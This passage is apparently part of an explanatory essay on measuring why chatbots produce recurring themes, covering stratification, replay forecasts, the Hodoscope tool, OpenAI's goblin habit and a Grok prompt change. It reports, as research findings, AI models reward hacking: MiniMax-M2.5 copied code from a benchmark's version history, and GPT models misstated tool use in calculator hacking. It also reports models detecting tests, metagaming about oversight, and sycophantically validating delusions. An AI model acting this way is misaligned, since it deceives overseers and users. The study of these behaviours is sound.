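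Stratification removes this effect by comparing the models within each topic. A has 70% of the 2,000 spiritual conversations, so we would expect it to have 70% of the 200 cases, or 140. It does have 140, and r is 0. Both models are still disposed to produce the theme in spiritual conversations, but A's disposition is no stronger than B's.

The users and the model may each account for part of the excess. If A had 160 of the 200 cases, the unadjusted comparison would show an excess of 60. Within the spiritual conversations, the excess would be only 20, so the other 40 would come from the mix of topics. The theme would occur in 11.4% of A's spiritual conversations and 6.7% of B's, and the residual would drop from 8.6 to about 3.3. This is still decent evidence of a difference between the models if the analyst picked the theme beforehand.

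In a real example, Huang and colleagues compared Claude 3 Opus with newer Sonnet models, both overall and in two kinds of task. The mixed sample in the table is the study's main sample, 91% of which came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Response and kind of conversation | Mixed sample | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all subjective conversations | 28.2% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
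| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Strong resistance, all subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Overall, Opus strongly resisted its users at least three times as often as the others, but it resisted them slightly less often in both tasks the researchers compared. Creative writing made up 15.3% of Opus's conversations, so it accounts for only about 1.2 of the 9.5 percentage points. Most of the resistance occurred in other tasks, where Opus may have been quicker to object or its users may have made more objectionable requests.

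Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus's stronger tendency to express values persists when they control for the task. The table backs this up for strong support in creative writing, where Opus is still well ahead, but not for resistance, or for strong support in software development.

Privacy protection makes stratification harder. Clio normally let the researchers relate only two attributes at a time, such as the theme and the model, but stratification also needs the topic. Huang and colleagues got around this limit for their mirroring figures by sorting conversations by type of response, then extracting the values separately within each type. An analyst could sort by topic instead, but would have to plan this in advance.

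### Separate effects for the user, the topic and the model

Strata become too small when an analyst wants to allow for topic, language, length and product all at once. A regression can handle them together by giving each its own effect:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + model + topic + user

Here p is the probability that a conversation contains the theme, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The program estimates the terms on the right from the data. If model A's effect is 0.69 higher than B's, the odds of the theme are twice as high with A as with B in every topic (e^0.69 ≈ 2). A theme that B produces in 10% of spiritual conversations would appear in about 18% of A's, and one that B produces in 0.1% of coding conversations would appear in about 0.2% of A's. If A has higher odds of the theme only in spiritual conversations, the equation needs an extra term for that combination of model and topic.

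The user's effect, a person's own tendency to draw out the theme whichever model they use, is the hardest to estimate. If nobody has used both models, the data can't show whether model A produces the theme or its users would draw it out of any model. Common programs still print an estimate because they assume that people's tendencies are unrelated to their choice of model, but that assumption may be false.

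People who have used both models are therefore especially informative. Suppose that 500 people discussed spiritual matters once with each model, and that 15 of them got the theme from only one, 12 from A and 3 from B. If both models were equally likely to produce the theme, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time. Even this comparison could mislead us if people turned to A when they were in a mystical mood.

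Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) sampled 309,815 subjective conversations equally from three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 for each combination of model and language. Equal sampling prevents a model from looking warm merely because many of its users write in Hindi, one of the languages in which Claude expressed the most warmth. The study then controlled statistically for each conversation's task and topic, and for the values the user had expressed.

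Differences between the models remained, but they were small. On a scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations closer to deference than the average, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 closer to caution. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 only about 61% of the time. A user could hardly notice this difference from a few chats, though it is easy to detect in 100,000 conversations per model.

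The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out remaining bias between languages. The results match what Anthropic and its users had already said about these models, though The Decoder notes that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions isn't an independent check.

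Controls can also remove too much. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that even if researchers assign people to chatbots at random, the resulting conversations aren't random, because each person helps to steer them. The model steers them too. Suppose a model introduces a spiritual theme in its second reply and the user takes it up. An analyst who classifies the whole conversation as spiritual, then compares it only with other spiritual conversations, has removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. Classifying the topic from the user's first message is safer because the model can't have influenced that message within the conversation, although memory or an earlier chat may have.

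### Vulnerable users or a validating model?

What the model and the user each contribute matters more when the theme is a user's delusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs or to leave their moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

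About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all use. So a provider whose customers mostly wanted relationship advice would have a much higher overall rate than one whose customers mostly wrote code, even if both offered the same model.

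The cluster descriptions suggest what the users contributed and what the model contributed. Some users believed that a conspiracy was following them, and others believed that they were prophets or divine beings. The model answered both groups with emphatic phrases such as "CONFIRMED". Sharma and colleagues found that this kind of flattering agreement was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs, while outright invention was rare. Most users in these conversations sought validation and built on it when they got it.

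So the beliefs came mostly from the users, while the model supplied the validation. This is reasonable evidence of a disposition to validate what such users say, but not of a disposition towards conspiracies or prophecy. The evidence is stronger because the same emphatic language recurred with unrelated beliefs. However, a language model wrote the descriptions, and its illustrative quotations weren't verbatim, so the wording may look more uniform than it was.

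Disempowerment potential was also more common when users were more vulnerable. Vulnerable people may ask for validation more often, or the model may validate them more readily than other people who make the same request. Only the second explanation would be a disposition to treat vulnerable users differently. To separate these explanations, an analyst would have to compare similar requests from people who did and didn't show signs of vulnerability.

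Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Riskier subjects, such as relationships, also made up a growing share of the conversations.

An invented example shows how to divide such a rise between the two causes. Suppose risky subjects grow from 10% to 15% of conversations, the rate within them grows from 5% to 7%, and the rate elsewhere stays at 0.5%. The overall rate then rises from 0.95% to 1.475%, or by 0.525 percentage points. The change in subjects accounts for 0.275 points, which is the change in their share times the average gap between the two rates, or 0.05 × (6% − 0.5%). The change in the rate within risky subjects accounts for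 the other 0.25 points, which is their average share times the change in the rate, or 0.125 × 2%.

In the real data, the rate did rise within the risky subjects, so a change of subjects can't explain the whole trend. But the new models didn't necessarily cause the rest. Users also appeared more vulnerable over time, and Sharma and colleagues give three possible reasons: people's lives had become harder, people had grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people had begun to leave ratings. They consider the first unlikely. The mix of rated conversations might also change because the models improved. If 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about basic failures, the disempowering share is 3%. If better models eliminate 300 of the complaints, the same 30 conversations make up 4.3% of the remaining 700.

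The increase also took several months, so new models alone probably can't explain it. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

The mix of users can itself be an effect of the model. Sharma and colleagues point out that models with different personalities attract different people. A model that readily confirms users' beliefs that they are prophets may attract more people who believe this about themselves. An analyst should adjust for this change in users when estimating how the model treats a given person, but not when estimating how a release affected the total number of such conversations, because the new users are part of that effect.

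### Letting differences between groups reveal the theme

The methods so far need a starting theme or set of questions. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) present a tool that looks for whatever one group does more than the others. They built it for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching files or running commands.

A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one on what the agent did and one on why. It leaves out the names of files, libraries and functions, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get nearly the same summary. The program turns the summaries into embeddings and arranges them on a two-dimensional map. It then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For group g at point x, the density difference is

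Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − the average of f(x) over the other groups

where f is a group's density. If one model has a density of 2.0 at some point and two others have 0.1 and 0.3, the difference is 1.8, and the map shows the area in red. The program can also suggest an order in which to read the actions. It favours those in distinctive areas that are far from any already on the list, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading near-copies.

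The tool uncovered an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions that searched the project's version history. The model was copying the original code, which was still there. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

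Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so MiniMax-M2.5 apparently went from eight solved tasks to three, while each of the others lost two. The model that stood out on the map was therefore not the only one that copied. The flaw in the benchmark made copying possible, and MiniMax-M2.5 seems to have exploited it most.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much reading Hodoscope saves by counting the actions a reviewer would read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehaviour. In three datasets, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 with Hodoscope's order and 6, 91 and 29 with a random order, so Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The researchers already knew which group contained the misbehaviour and searched only that group. The reduction could be smaller for someone who has to check every group without knowing whether any contains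 misbehaviour.

Hodoscope compares models and tasks rather than users. In Commit0, every model faced the same tasks, so differences in what users wanted couldn't create the cluster. But people use Claude and DeepSeek for different things, so a map of ordinary chats with the two models would probably turn red first around coding and role-play. An analyst would have to balance the topics beforehand or draw a separate map for each topic.

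The summaries should work well for chats. In one dataset, removing them raised the average number of actions before the first case from 3 to 31, probably because actions from the same project clustered together. A summary that omitted a chat's subject could likewise cluster a honeycomb in a spreadsheet answer with a beehive in a recipe. The groups could be two versions of a model, chats with memory on and off, or a product's personality settings. One such setting accounted for a disproportionate share of ChatGPT's goblins.

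A theme that all the groups share produces little contrast, so Elias the lighthouse keeper would hardly show up in a comparison of current models. A very rare theme may not form a visible cluster. A distinctive cluster may be harmless, so Hodoscope leaves the judgement to a person who can click on any point and read the original action, though this is seldom possible with private conversations.

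## What happens when another model is given the same conversations?

Replay gives two models the same conversations. An analyst cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages, has another model write the next response, and checks that response for the theme. If two models continue the same 100,000 conversations and one mentions bees three times as often, the difference can't come from who the users were or what they asked. Matching conversations by topic can't fully rule out those causes, because people who ask about the same subject may still ask in different ways.

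Williams and colleagues used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, and they call the full procedure deployment simulation. They looked for problems such as invented facts and hate speech, but the same procedure could measure how often a model uses a favourite word or adopts a mystical persona.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Let Y be a model already in use and X the model that the company wants to release. The procedure has five steps.

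1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next response under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Run an automated audit over the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, fix the instructions of a grader, which is a model that labels responses, and measure how often it finds a case.
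5. After X's release, apply the same graders to X's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X answering the openings of conversations from model Y's deployment. The prevalence of category c among those answers is r_c(X → Y), and r_c(X) is its prevalence once X has users of its own. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was therefore r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2), and it was accurate if it was close to r_c(GPT-5.4).

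The study's 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour in the last response of each conversation. Eleven categories concerned harmful content or the treatment of vulnerable users. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as telling the user that work was continuing in the background when it wasn't.

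The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at GPT-5.4's real rates until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods, and correcting both made their own method look worse.

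### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these with replay in cases where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In the categories that both methods cover, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all the categories, replay was right in 84% of such cases.

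Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change there. Without those three cases, replay scores 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 of 10. Replay still looks better, but ten cases is a small sample.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and model. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for simply assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

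Replay gave a better forecast than that assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the score the team had chosen in advance. It was better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
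|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts as true after reasoning that they aren't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The score gives most weight to common behaviours. The bad forecast for invented facts almost exactly cancelled the good one for tool results, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. So I don't think the average shows that replay is useless. Forecasts of large changes matter more to someone investigating a sudden new theme, and replay did very well on tool results, where the rate tripled and replay predicted it to within 5%.

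### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what its developers intended. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period they studied.

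Public reports would probably have missed this disposition. A sum done in the wrong tool can still come out right, so few users would have had reason to post about it. The team's audit later detected the behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is only one success, though, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The forecast of its rate for GPT-5.4 was the worst in the study. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

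### Changed conversations or an imperfect copy of the product?

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things. It can also fail because the simulated product differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own and replayed GPT-5.4 on those too. With r for the rate of one category, the error then splits into two factors:

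r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The middle fraction compares the same model in the same simulation on different openings, so it measures the effect of changing the conversations. The last fraction compares GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in the live product, both on conversations from its own users, so it measures the simulation's error. The two errors can cancel. If the rates are 40, 20 and 40 per 100,000, the forecast is exactly right even though each fraction is off by a factor of two.

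The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5). The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation used different software from the live product to generate responses, which they say they have since fixed.

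An analyst can check for this kind of fault before trusting a replay, by replaying the old model on its own conversations. It is safer to compare the new model's replay with that one than with real traffic. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. An analyst who compared that with GPT-5.2's real rate would have predicted a fall of about a third. One who compared the two simulated rates would have predicted hardly any change, which is closer to what happened (a rise to 63.4).

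Conversations are harder to reproduce faithfully when the model uses tools. An AI agent that edits files or sends network requests would be acting on systems that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' sessions with its coding tool Codex, the team used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

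A second model, GPT-5.4, then compared a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the simulation can be realistic enough that GPT-5.4 can't distinguish it from the real continuation, though a subtler flaw might still affect how an agent behaves.

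### Two models and two groups of users

Replay also makes it possible to measure how much of a difference between two chatbots comes from the models and how much from their users. Suppose two companies' chatbots, A and B, have different users, and a mystical persona appears in 60 of every 10,000 responses from A but only 10 of every 10,000 from B. Replaying each model on the other's conversations gives the two missing rates, which are A's rate with B's users and B's rate with A's users.

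| | Openings from A's users | Openings from B's users |
|---|---|---|
| Model A answers | 60 | 20 |
| Model B answers | 15 | 10 |

Model B produces 10 cases with its own users. Replacing B with model A adds 10 cases, while keeping B but switching to A's users adds 5. Making both changes adds 50, so the other 35 come from the interaction between A and its users. Most of the gap therefore exists because A has a disposition that its own users' conversations bring out.

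It seems better to publish all four rates than to divide the interaction between the two causes, as some people prefer. Dividing it means averaging each cause's effect. Changing the model has an effect of 45 with A's users and 10 with B's, or 27.5 on average. Changing the users has an effect of 40 with model A and 5 with model B, or 22.5 on average. The two averages add up to 50, but they hide how much the model's effect depends on who is asking.

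The size of the interaction also depends on whether we subtract the rates or divide them. Here A's rate is four times B's with A's users and twice B's with B's users, so there is an interaction either way. If B had produced 30 cases with A's users, A's rate would have been twice B's with both groups of users. Dividing would then show no interaction, but subtracting would still show one of 20.

Before a release, a company that wants a forecast can fill in only one of the two missing cells, because the new model's users haven't had their conversations yet. It can fill in the other after the release if it still runs the old model. The comparison is useful even between versions of one model, because rates drift while the model stays the same. In the typical category that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from that model to the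 next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this drift, but a company that only compares rates before and after a release could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

### Themes that need more than one reply

The openings also contain model A's replies. If A introduces the mystical persona in its second reply and model B, given the same conversation, continues it, an analyst using the table will wrongly attribute the persona to A's users. The analyst can avoid this by replaying only users' first messages, but this leaves out the long conversations where such personas usually develop.

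Replay can also miss a theme that builds up over a conversation. Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of introducing a persona in each reply and never drops it afterwards. In a real conversation, the chance that the persona is present by the twentieth reply is about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). If the analyst replays only the twentieth reply of a conversation in which the old model showed no persona, the chance is 0.1%, which underestimates the theme by a factor of about 20.

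The forecasts most likely to suffer from this were too low. Replay predicted 10.6 cases of encouraging emotional reliance per 100,000 responses, when the actual rate was 32.1, and 3.1 cases of reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs, when the actual rate was 5.2. The emotional reliance forecast was off by a factor of about 3, and changed conversations could account for a factor of at most 2.5, so the old model's replies can't fully explain the error. That limit is reassuring, because GPT-5.4's own conversations include any effects that built up from its earlier replies. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

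However, these were successive models from one company, tracked on 20 particular behaviours. I would expect a larger error for spiral personas if someone replayed GPT-4o on conversations that users had with a much drier model. Simulating a whole conversation would require another model to play the user, and that model's habits would affect the conversation.

### How rare a theme can replay detect?

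If we replay 100,000 independent conversations and find no cases of a theme, we can say with 95% confidence that the theme's rate is below about 3 in 100,000, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 5%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of conversations. If the grader recognises only half of the cases, the limit doubles.

Williams and colleagues had seven times as many conversations but arrived at nearly the same threshold, because discovering an unknown behaviour is harder than counting a known one. They assumed their audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten such behaviours and wanted a 95% chance of missing none of them, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%. The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations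 found nothing new. If the audit is as sensitive as they assumed, this supports the claim that no new misbehaviour was more common than the threshold.

Comparing two models takes even more data. If one model produces a theme in 2 of every 100,000 responses and another in 4, the difference after replaying 100,000 openings will be about two cases, which could easily be chance. With a million openings, the counts will be about 20 and 40, and the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error. Sampling many responses to each opening helps less than adding openings, because a theme may depend on a few unusual conversations that aren't in the sample.

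For very rare themes, the analyst can choose conversations where the theme is more likely, then correct for that choice. Suppose 1% of conversations are about spiritual matters, and a persona appears in 1 in 1,000 of those and nowhere else. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one case on average, while 100,000 spiritual conversations would contain about 100. Multiplying the rate among spiritual conversations by 1% gives the overall rate. But the analyst must guess correctly where to look, because cases in other kinds of conversation would go uncounted. Without such methods, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a sample of a million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

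### Models that recognise a test

Developers could more easily give two models the same invented prompts instead of real conversations, but models often recognise invented prompts as tests. This is called evaluation awareness. A disposition that appears only when a model thinks someone is testing it is little evidence of how the model will behave with users.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure evaluation awareness in three ways. One was metagaming, which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defined as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. For example, a model told not to use code may reason that someone could be monitoring its tool calls. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is being tested, and it can be wrong about what the graders want.

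| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the whole transcript, classifies it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model metagames | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The traditional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

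Newer models seem to suspect more often that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government before their release. In 96% of the runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's news report on AISI's findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned mental arithmetic and can still dodge monitoring?"). If this suspicion changes a model's behavior, the test shows almost nothing about how the model behaves without it.

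The evidence is mixed on whether suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, although models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better there. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved or worsened its results considerably, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

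On the other hand, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a single line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%. The line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. It hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could also infer the purpose of the test from a line about measuring behaviour. But peralice's result comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

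Tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and no standard method corrects for this. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Replaying real conversations would be one way to find out.

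A model that suspects nearly every conversation is a test might also suspect a replay. The forecast could still be accurate if the model is as suspicious in the replay as it is with real users. GPT-5.2's rates of suspicion are roughly equal in the two settings, but each new model needs to be checked separately.

For the dishonesty categories, the graders read the model's chain of thought, which may contain the only evidence that a fact is invented. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. If a new model's chain of thought no longer contains what the graders look for, its measured rate of dishonesty will fall even if its behaviour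 is unchanged. This problem doesn't affect themes in the visible reply, such as a favourite word.

### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can replay public conversations but not a provider's private ones. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in each conversation.

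The forecasts were worse than those from private data, but still informative. They missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. In the misalignment categories, the average error was 3.1 when the chain of thought was hidden from the graders and 2.5 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

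WildChat's age is an advantage for some themes. Its users wrote their messages before seeds for spiral personas began to circulate in 2025, so if a model produced such a persona in reply to one of those messages, the user couldn't have copied a seed. But its age also makes it a poor guide to later features, such as agents with many tools. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since all its conversations were with ChatGPT.

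To replay the conversations faithfully, an outsider would need the consumer product's system prompt, memory and tools. Calling a model directly leaves these out, so a theme that depends on any of them could disappear. The outsider would also need access to the earlier version of the model and a grader checked against human judgement.

The real rate is the hardest thing to obtain. Williams and colleagues needed OpenAI's access to GPT-5.4's conversations to discover that their forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. An outsider with the same forecast would have concluded that the behaviour had almost vanished. Providers could prevent such mistakes without sharing any transcripts by publishing the graders' instructions and their measured rates for a list of behaviours after each model release.

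## Is the cause the training, the instructions or a fault in the service?

Once an analyst knows that a theme doesn't come from the users, they still have to find out which part of the provider's system produces it. Training may have built the theme into the model's weights. The system prompt may include instructions that produce it, deliberately or by accident. Or the servers, or the software that picks each token, may have a fault even though the weights and the prompt are fine. Users can't easily tell these causes apart, because in each case a chatbot that behaved normally last week now behaves strangely for many people at once.

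### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, as OpenAI reported in April 2026.

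This count ruled out selective reporting, because it covered ChatGPT's real traffic, not just the chats people had posted. Chance was also an unlikely explanation, since the researcher had named the words before anyone counted them. But the count didn't show what caused the mentions of goblins. A popular new game about goblins could have had the same effect.

The numbers didn't alarm OpenAI until GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, when staff and users noticed a bigger increase. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. We can compare the number of mentions per response with and without Nerdy:

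(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI took this 78-fold difference as evidence against an internet trend as the cause, since a trend should have affected all the personalities more evenly. At least two other explanations remained: the playful prompt might invite talk of goblins, or people who choose a nerdy chatbot might talk more about fantasy games.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex to analyse outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the scores of outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores of those that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' interests can't explain this, since the outputs being compared answered the same problem.

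OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked. The smallest number that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour the creatures in each dataset, it would favour them in 16 or more of the 21 about 1.3% of the time. The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, which often mentioned goblins, but training would have encouraged the goblins either way.

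The reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't obviously explain the goblins in other chats. OpenAI therefore tracked responses with and without the prompt throughout training. As creatures became more common with the prompt, they became more common without it by nearly the same proportion.

An invented example shows how the habit could spread while staying concentrated in Nerdy. Suppose goblins appear in 780 of every 100,000 responses with the Nerdy prompt and in 10 of every 100,000 without it. If training doubles both rates, they become 1,560 and 20. The ratio is still 78, but people who have never chosen Nerdy now see goblins twice as often. We would expect this if training strengthened a general tendency that the prompt then multiplied. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because the responses without it changed too.

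GPT-5.5's responses confirmed this. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used the words more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the model's fine-tuning examples included many with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, developers reused some of these outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the model learned the habit again from those. The examples also contained too many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

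The feedback loop is plausible, but finding goblins in the examples doesn't show how much those examples contributed to the habit. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It doesn't report how often a model trained after these changes mentions goblins, which would be the most direct test of its explanation.

### When does a habit spread beyond its prompt?

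Experiments with smaller models support the idea that a habit learned under one system prompt can spread to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always contained the word "goblin". They repeated this with 15 different system prompts and tested each resulting model under the other prompts too.

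After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of its responses under that prompt and in 39% under other prompts. After training under a prompt that described a playful mentor, the gap between the two rates was about 62 percentage points, so the habit appeared mostly under the training prompt. In general, the more a training prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with no system prompt, the less the habit spread to other prompts. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

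The playful mentor resembles Nerdy, and in ChatGPT too, goblins were far more common with the prompt than without it. Earlier training may help explain why they spread beyond the prompt. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins without a system prompt, then trained it on them under a persona. The average gap was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier training. Part of this drop was to be expected, because the model had already learned to mention goblins everywhere. But the earlier goblin training also made sycophancy, an unrelated habit, spread further when the model learned it later, reducing its gap from 20.7 points to 7.4. Goblins in OpenAI's general fine-tuning examples could have had a similar effect, although Zhao and colleagues taught their models the habit by example, not through a reward.

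### A changed prompt at xAI

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, kept raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. It did so on the social network X even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI later said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

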